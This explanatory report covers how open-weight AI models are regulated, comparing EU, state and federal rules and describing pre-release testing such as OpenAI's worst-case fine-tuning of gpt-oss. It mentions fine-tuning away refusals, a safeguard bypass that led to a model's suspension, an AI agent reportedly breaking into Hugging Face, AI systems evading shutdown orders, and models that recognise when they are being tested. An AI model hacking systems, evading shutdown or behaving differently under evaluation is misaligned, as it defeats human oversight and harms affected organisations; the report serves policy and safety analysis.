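# How open-weight AI developers prepare for and respond to regulation of open model releases

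## What is an open-weight model, and why is it hard to regulate?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and change it. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1 are well-known examples. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers that its developer or an approved host controls, and outsiders can only send it requests and receive its answers. Open-weight models are hard to regulate because many proposed AI rules assume that the developer can watch how people use a model and step in when something goes wrong, and a developer can do very little of this after publishing the weights.

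### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, and its weights determine what that output is. Training sets the values of these weights using a great many examples, according to a 2024 report by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. Training is expensive. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the computing bill for Meta's Llama 2 series at around $6 million in early-2024 cloud prices. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing today's leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the finished weights are files that cost almost nothing to copy, and anyone with a copy gets the result of the training without paying for it.

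Anyone with a copy of the model can also fine-tune it, which means training it on new examples, often a fairly small set, to adjust the weights and change its behaviour. A hospital can fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and a university can adapt one to a language that the original developer neglected. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, because a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from training and is stored in the same weights. This can happen by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else, and standard tests often missed the change.

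Some changes to a model need no new data. Quantization stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine, pruning deletes some of the weights, and merging combines several models into one. Each method produces a derivative model, which its maker can also publish. According to NTIA, these changes typically take much less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch.

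Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires only those outputs, so a competitor that can collect enough of them can distil a closed model too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that distillation takes far less computing power than training from scratch, which is why it often comes up in arguments about Chinese open-weight models.

### Degrees of openness

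OpenAI published its first language model, GPT-1, with code and weights. It released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a smaller version, because it feared misuse such as influence campaigns, and it did not release the weights of GPT-3. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026), Meta offered the weights of Llama to approved researchers and officials in February 2023, and someone leaked them to the public within about a week. Meta at first tried to take the copies down, but in July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek also released open-weight models.

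The Llama leak also shows that "open" and "closed" are the ends of a range. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides the range into six levels of access, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with seven. In the table, an API is an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
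| Fully closed | Nothing: the developer keeps the model for itself | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's terms | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and change the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
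| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study how the developer trained it, within the licence's limits | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, without limits on use | OLMo (Ai2) |

Most of the argument about regulation concerns the bottom three rows, where the weights have been released. Most models in those rows are not open source, though people often use that label for all of them. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a stricter definition for AI. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

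Volunteers tested this definition on existing models. EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's OLMo and Google's T5 passed, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible legal terms. Some critics find the definition too lax and want it to require developers to release the training data, without which nobody can fully reproduce a model. The Initiative replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, because the law often forbids developers to share data, such as medical records, that they may lawfully train on.

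Open-weight models also have different licences. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) notes that some Qwen models use Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a modified licence with extra conditions for some very large commercial users. These differences matter legally because the EU's AI Act partly exempts some open models from its duties. They matter less for safety, since a person who has the weights and wants to misuse the model can ignore the licence.

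### What a developer gives up with the weights

A closed developer can withdraw a model and add safeguards after release, as Anthropic did in June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government, worried about a reported way around the model's safeguards, ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it removed access for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and the model was available again the next day.

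Anthropic could do all of this because it controlled every machine that ran the model. Requests to a closed model pass through servers where the developer can monitor them, and Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to defeat the safeguards. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer receives no data to monitor.

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests and add filters, such as classifiers, to block them. The filters are separate programs, so a person with the weights can run the model without them. Fine-tuning can remove the trained refusals.

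A closed developer can patch a flaw for every user at once by replacing the model on its own servers. An open-weight developer can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and anyone who was exploiting the flaw will keep the old one. A closed developer can suspend an abusive customer's account, but people who run downloaded weights themselves don't need an account. A site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy of a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but a determined person will find the files elsewhere. Mistral, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

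Developers may keep some control over a model after releasing it. Many people use open models through commercial services such as Together AI or Amazon Bedrock, which know what models they are running, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with them. This is more promising for very large models, which few people can run on their own hardware. Licence terms are a weaker form of control. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Llama models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

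Closed developers also have incomplete control over their models. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safeguards. Customers who are allowed to fine-tune a closed model can sometimes train away its refusals. Anyone who stole the weights would have everything that someone who downloads an open-weight model has, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025.

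Even so, the difference is large enough to change what a rule can sensibly require. With an open release, developers have to do nearly all their testing and add nearly all safeguards before publication. Afterwards, it is hard to say who is responsible for a harm, because it may come from a derivative of a derivative, made by someone the original developer doesn't know.

### Who publishes weights, and what they gain

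Companies that release open-weight models give away something expensive. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimated from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Developers presumably expect further benefits later, and which benefits they expect depends a good deal on what else they sell.

Nvidia sells chips. According to McGraw Hill's *Why AI’s Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI* (2026), more capable models encourage people to build more AI applications, which need chips and servers regardless of who made the model. Nvidia also releases its own Nemotron models and is developing a base model with Mistral, according to NVIDIA's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*. Microsoft has invested heavily in closed AI, but it also runs a major cloud platform and can earn money from customers there whichever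 kind of model they choose.

A start-up has no chip or cloud business to fall back on. The French company Mistral uses free downloads to find customers. According to Sacra's *OpenAI Open Weights Challenge Mistral*, programmers start with the open model, and their employers pay for hosted access, private installations and support once a project goes into production. Reflection and Arcee are American start-ups that also build open-weight models. A limit on releasing weights would restrict how companies of this kind reach buyers, so they have more at stake than Nvidia or Microsoft.

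Ai2 and EleutherAI publish data and code along with the weights because they are non-profits whose purpose is research. To learn how a model acquired its biases, for example, a researcher has to compare the model with its training data.

Chinese labs, mainly DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai, tend to release their weights. Open weights let foreign customers use a Chinese model without sending any data to China, which probably wins over some who would otherwise refuse. The labs also sell access to the same models cheaply. The software vendor MindStudio gives DeepSeek V4's price as $1.74 per million input tokens (fragments of words), compared with $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These models are also no longer far behind the best American systems. Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached their performance in July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does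 not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and its release set off a dispute in Washington over whether to restrict such models.

OpenAI, Google and Meta release the weights of some models and keep others closed. Google sells access to Gemini and gives away the Gemma family. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Companies that do both can supply customers who insist on running a model themselves and still charge for access to their best models. They would also lose less than Mistral if a government limited open releases.

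Hosts and advocates often appear beside developers in policy debates, but their position is different. Hugging Face is mainly a host. It stores and distributes other people's models, and Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 that generate text in 2025. A rule aimed at hosts would concern what it must take down. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation are advocates with a long history in open-source software. All three signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against premature restrictions on open models, which had more than 270 signatories by early August 2026. Other signatories include Uber and Spotify, which are better known as users of AI, and Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The number of signatures is therefore a poor guide to how many organisations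 would have to change what they do if a law restricted the release of weights.

### Marginal risk

Arguments about whether a release is too dangerous are usually about its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If an open model correctly explains how a dangerous virus spreads, but Wikipedia gives the same facts, the release has added nothing to what a user could find out. The release would give users new information if the model explained a laboratory step that no public source describes and that closed models refuse to discuss.

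Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure. The analyst identifies the threat and who poses it, then assesses the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The next steps are to look for evidence that open models increase the risk, assess how easily society could defend itself against the increase, and state the assumptions behind the analysis. The result depends heavily on what open models are compared with. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from closed models, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from open weights already in circulation.

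The last comparison is a problem because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that every model in a long series can pass the test while the total risk climbs. NTIA also cautioned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another.

Timing also makes regulation difficult. Most research on what models can do uses models that are already out, and NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify withholding a model's weights might appear only after the developer had released them. A regulator could still order the developer of a closed model to shut off access, but such an order wouldn't disable copies of open weights that people had already downloaded.

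## Which rules reach an open release, and which can its developer not obey?

Most AI rules now in force apply to large open-weight models, and their developers can obey nearly all of these rules. The EU and California mainly require developers to write documents, run tests and file reports, which they can do whether or not they publish the weights. A developer cannot fully obey a rule that requires it to control a model after release, for example by shutting the model down, recalling it or keeping it from certain people. Members of the US Congress have proposed several such rules, but the bill that most explicitly requires shutdown seems not to cover a company that only offers its weights for download.

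### What the rules demand

| Duty | What it involves | Can the developer comply once the weights are public? |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Describing the model, its training and its intended uses | Yes |
| Safety framework | Publishing a plan for assessing and limiting severe risks, and following it | Yes, if the plan does not depend on controlling every copy |
| Pre-release testing or approval | Testing the model, or letting a government or outside body test it | No, it has to do this beforehand |
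| Incident reporting | Telling an authority about serious harm or loss of control | Only for incidents it learns about |
| Shutdown capability | Being able to stop the model or cut off a user | Only on its own servers |
| Liability for derivative models | Paying for harm that a modified version causes | It can pay, but it cannot control the modifications |
| Export control | Keeping the model from foreign recipients who lack a licence | No |
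| Ban by country of origin | Government bodies or companies stop using the model | The duty falls on users, so the developer has nothing to do |

Safety frameworks are the most common requirement in recent laws on the most capable models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around them, even as governments have become less keen on regulating AI. Each developer writes its own framework, so an open-weight company can base one on tests it runs before release. It should not copy a closed competitor's promises to monitor accounts or withdraw a dangerous model, because it can't keep them for downloaded copies, and under California's law a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework.

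A developer can only report incidents it knows about, and an open-weight developer has to hear about misuse from researchers, the police or the press. It will therefore probably report fewer incidents than a closed developer with an equally dangerous model, and a regulator would be wrong to treat the lower count as evidence of safety.

A rule that requires approval before release is easy to obey in principle, because the developer still holds the only copies of the weights. But the regulator's decision is harder for an open model than for a closed one, because revoking approval later would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. A cautious regulator would presumably ask for more evidence before approving an open model, even if the law treats open and closed models alike.

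The developer of an open model could face liability claims over models that others derive from it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it may exempt a university's model but not a company's. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. This gives the original developer some protection, but a victim could still argue that the harm came from a defect in the original model, such as safeguards that were too easy to remove.

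### The EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 53 requires their developers to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 54, a developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

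Advocates of open-source models lobbied for special treatment while the EU negotiated the law. Developers of these models are exempt from the first two duties and don't need a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the training-data summary. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. This test is looser than the Open Source Initiative's because it doesn't require the training code.

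The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set out which licences qualify. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or restricts companies above a certain number of users. Llama models do not qualify because Meta's licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, but Qwen models under Apache 2.0 do. The Commission allows licences to require credit to the developer and to place narrow restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights. The developer may not charge for the model but can sell optional services alongside it.

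An open-source model loses the exemption if it poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Article 51 presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including by simulating attacks, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft and tampering. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

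Some open-weight models far exceed the EU's threshold for training computation, while other capable ones fall well below it. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per training token for each weight the model uses. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, the model behind R1, uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek nevertheless reported that V3 beat the Llama model on most benchmarks. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but the developer has no automatic duty to notify it.

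The guidelines also treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one, with legal duties of their own, if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less, so most people who adapt an open model gain no duties under this part of the Act. When the original developer assesses the model's risks, it has to anticipate what those people might do.

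Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An open-weight developer could obey only in part, by taking down its own copy and asking hosts to do the same. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who disobey up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California, New York and Illinois

California passed SB 53, its law on the most advanced models, in 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The law calls such a company a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes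 Federal* points out that revenue matters only for the second category, in New York as well as California, so a small company with a very large model still has some duties.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to modify or copy, which closely describes an open release. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, covering, for example, its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. This broadly means the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Only large developers face the law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

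California's legislators seem to have considered open releases when writing some of the law's details. A large developer's framework must explain how it protects its unreleased weights, because a duty to protect all weights from transfer would have amounted to a ban on publishing them. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form, which resembles the marginal-risk comparison. But the public source can't itself be a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that an older open-weight model gives it too, which partly prevents each release from raising the baseline for the next.

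Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Because the reporting period starts at discovery, an open-weight developer does not break the law by failing to report an incident it never heard about.

The law is less clear about derivative models. It counts the computation used in a model's original training as well as in any later fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell whether a small company that fine-tunes somebody else's 10²⁶-operation model has trained a frontier model. If it has, California might require a transparency report from each of the thousands of people who adapt an open model, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended.

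New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has largely the same thresholds as California's law but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois goes further on verification and will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *United States*. An open-weight developer can pass such an audit without controlling its released models if it kept good records of its tests and decisions.

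### The bills in Congress

No federal statute yet imposes comparable duties, and the White House's testing framework is voluntary. As of early December 2026, the main proposals for mandatory rules are the AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch bill on 23 July. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend individual accounts and shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps after an incident. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack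 raises alarms* (2026) lists possible triggers, including at least ten deaths, $100 million in economic damage, or an AI system evading a shutdown order. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company only if it meets three conditions. It must operate a model, or a system that contains one, whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. It must offer the model to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". It must also have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year.

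A company that only publishes weights appears to fail the first two conditions. It doesn't operate the copies that people download, and a download is quite different from a hosted service, although a lawyer might try to fit it under "other similar mechanism". The company might also fail the third condition, because the bill counts only revenue from the technology, so a firm that made billions from advertising and gave its models away could fall outside the bill.

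The revenue condition is ambiguous in another way, because "such technology" could mean one particular model or every model a company has above the cost limit. If it meant one model, the bill wouldn't cover a new release at first, since the release would have no revenue from the previous year. The sponsors probably didn't want that, so the broader reading seems more plausible.

The bill could apply to companies that host open models, since a company can be covered even if it didn't develop the model it operates. A cloud provider that earned enough from running someone else's weights would have to be able to shut down its own service.

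The exclusion of download-only releases might not last. Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year afterwards, considering, among other factors, how developers make their weights available. The department could confirm that the duties don't apply to published weights, or it could extend the duties to them. Developers would then have to maintain a shutdown capability that nobody has, which in practice would ban the commercial release of weights above the cost limit. The bill exempts companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

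Lieu has mostly justified the bill by pointing to the conduct of closed models. In an interview in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he said the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies. That justification fits a bill about hosted services, but if an equally capable open-weight model did the same on a user's own computer, the bill as written would give the government no one to order to stop it.

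The FRONTIER Act resembles the state laws more closely. The version that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July had a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which the Commerce Department could adjust (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that all frontier developers would publish information about a new or substantially modified model by the time they deployed it. Large developers would also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The very largest would hire government-licensed outside verifiers to continually assess their governance, monitoring and risk reduction.

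An open-weight developer could do most of this. The verifiers would have less to examine after release, because the developer cannot monitor usage outside its own services. The discussion draft that preceded the bill, the Great American AI Act, would have exempted smaller companies. It counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A well-funded start-up with few sales could therefore have published a huge model without any of the duties that California imposes on small frontier developers.

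Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The July bill would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The revision would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal rules, according to Broadband Breakfast. An open-weight developer that obeyed the federal law would still have to check for stricter state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised act as the least prescriptive of the three newest proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR and SAFE proposals, however, it would let the government block dangerous models.

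Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act in a news release on 3 December. The Act would create a licensing system under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the verification. An open-weight developer could comply because the approval comes before the release.

The draft SAFE AI Act would go further. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, but it doesn't mention open weights. An emergency order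 against an open-weight model would be useful mainly before publication.

SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. For open-weight developers, much would depend on whether "their models" includes derivative models. If it did, a developer could owe damages for what a model does after a stranger has retrained it; otherwise, a small amount of fine-tuning might be enough to end the original developer's liability. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, which would be too late for any weights that developers published in the meantime.

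Two other bills could bring open releases under a testing rule. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, expressly defines deployment to include releasing an open-source system. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before their first release and after substantial modifications. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a review would take 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and that the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model. An open-weight company could follow this procedure for its own releases, but it could not make everyone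 who fine-tuned the model do the same.

Each of these bills is far from certain to pass. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for safety rules, but considers their scope and timing uncertain because Democrats will control Congress while a Republican holds the White House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### Why export controls fit published weights badly

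An export control requires a company to obtain a licence before it sends a controlled item to certain foreign recipients. To comply, the company has to know who the recipients are and be able to refuse them. A developer who posts weights publicly can do neither, and anyone who downloads the weights can pass them on.

US export law also generally exempts published information. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the rule's exemption for any model that had been "published", meaning that the public could get it and pass it on without restriction. Open-weight models such as Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen would qualify. A company might therefore need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but no licence to publish them worldwide. The Trump administration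 announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

The government could narrow the exemption, as it has for certain computer files used to make gun parts. Those files remain under export control even after someone posts them online. A similar rule for weights could stop an American company from publishing a new model, though it would probably face a free-speech challenge. It would not affect weights already in circulation or a developer in China. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that such controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For an unpublished model, the release itself and the chips needed to train it are possible chokepoints.

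The order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 worked because Anthropic hosted the model, although the order's legal basis was doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog discusses whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as an export. The government could argue that it does, because a user might distil the model and so get much of what the weights contain. But under existing rules, a technology is not released merely because someone could access it. Under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable form, rather than its human-readable source code, is not an export.

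According to Lawfare, the order was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips that train it. The next day, the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised that companies anywhere could run it on their own hardware. Customers who lost access to Fable could therefore turn to an open model that no American order could switch off.

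A ban by country of origin avoids this difficulty because it regulates users. The China FIREWALL Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would keep Chinese open-weight models off federal government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, MeriTalk reports. DeepSeek or Alibaba couldn't comply by changing a model, since the objection is to where it came from. American software companies would have to find out whether anything they sell to the government is based on a Chinese model, which could be difficult when a product uses a derivative of a derivative.

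### One model under three laws

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and publishes the weights in December 2026 under Apache 2.0. It does not host the model itself. The table compares two such companies, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue and the other a start-up with $40 million.

| Law | Company with over $500 million in revenue | Start-up with $40 million |
|---|---|---|
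| EU AI Act | All basic and systemic-risk duties | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, full transparency report, incident reports | Basic transparency report, incident reports |
| AI Kill Switch Act, if it passed | Probably not covered | Not covered |

The model was trained with 30 times the computation at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Its licence would otherwise qualify for the open-source exemption, but the exemption doesn't cover a model this large. Both companies have to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A small company gets no exemption from these duties, and the maximum fine could hurt it more. The maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the start-up, 3% of turnover is only $1.2 million, so it could be fined €15 million, more than a third of its annual revenue. Anyone who modified the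 model would become the provider of a new one only if they used more than 10²⁶ FLOP on the changes, and hardly any user could afford that much computation.

Training the model took three times California's compute threshold, so both companies are frontier developers under the state's law. The larger one has to publish its framework and its risk assessments, and the state can fine it if it doesn't follow the framework. The start-up has to publish a shorter report and tell the state about any critical incident it discovers, but it needs no framework and does not face the law's civil penalties. California has adjusted the burden to what each company can afford, even though the weights are equally dangerous in both cases.

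The Kill Switch bill first applies a $100 million threshold to the cost of the computing. Suppose an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training the model would then take about 208 million chip-hours and cost roughly $420 million, well above the threshold. A start-up with few sales would need investors' money to pay for this. On the same assumptions, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. As computing gets cheaper, it will buy more, so the bill would cover fewer models of a given size, while a threshold in FLOP would not change with prices.

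The start-up would fall outside the bill because of its revenue. The larger company would probably fall outside it too, because it neither runs the model for others nor sells access to it. If it later opened a hosted service and earned $500 million a year from it, the bill would apply, and Homeland Security could order it to shut the model down after an incident. The company could obey by switching off its servers, but every customer who had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

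## How do developers prepare a model for release under scrutiny?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test what malicious users could do with the model, compare the results with a written risk framework, and train in safeguards that are hard to remove. It can also publish documentation and a licence, release the model in stages, and then monitor the sites that host it. Most developers have reported little about the steps specific to open weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, examined the documentation of ten popular model families from 2025, each from a different developer. Six developers at least mentioned selecting training data for safety, but only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after being deliberately retrained for harm. None reported training a model to resist such retraining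 or releasing it in stages. Developers may have taken steps they did not report, but outsiders cannot check those.

### Testing the model as an attacker might change it

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can find the mistake in a set of laboratory instructions or break into a practice computer network. Developers of closed models run these tests too. According to Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company typically tests a version without safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. It also adds tests as a model improves, and would typically check whether a model that codes well could help with cyberattacks, for instance.

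In their joint *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese lab Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI recommend testing more capable models more thoroughly. An open model that outperforms the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while a model well below them would need only a simplified evaluation.

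Capability tests have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. Open-weight models pose a further problem because people will also use versions that the developer never tested. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, note that developers of earlier open models reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. A high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety if a user can train the refusals away.

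In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer retrains its own model as an attacker might. Wallace and colleagues did this at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They retrained the larger of the two gpt-oss models until it almost never refused unsafe requests, then trained it to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI kept the retrained versions private.

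For biology, the researchers gave the model a web browser and trained it on expert material. They tested it on four of their own tests, which covered topics such as unwritten laboratory know-how and errors in experimental procedures, and SecureBio, a non-profit, helped run four more. They mainly compared the model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. A model reaches High in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

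For cybersecurity, the researchers used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. The extra training barely helped. The model scored below o3, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network exercises without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy tool use, so a model that was generally more capable at long tasks might have done much better without any hacking training.

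OpenAI used these results to answer two questions in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the company's own training methods had not achieved this. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, and the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

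OpenAI retrained only its own model before comparing it with other open models. DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 would probably have scored higher after the same retraining, so the test more likely overstated the marginal risk of gpt-oss than understated it. But the test may have understated the absolute risk, because a patient attacker might have got further than the researchers did. They used small training sets and simple tools, and did not try teaching the model the material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

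The result also applies only to a model from 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and by July 2026 Kimi K3 was approaching the best American systems. A developer would have to repeat the whole exercise for a model of that kind. Not every developer has the experts, computing power and good training system that a convincing attack requires.

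### What the risk frameworks promise

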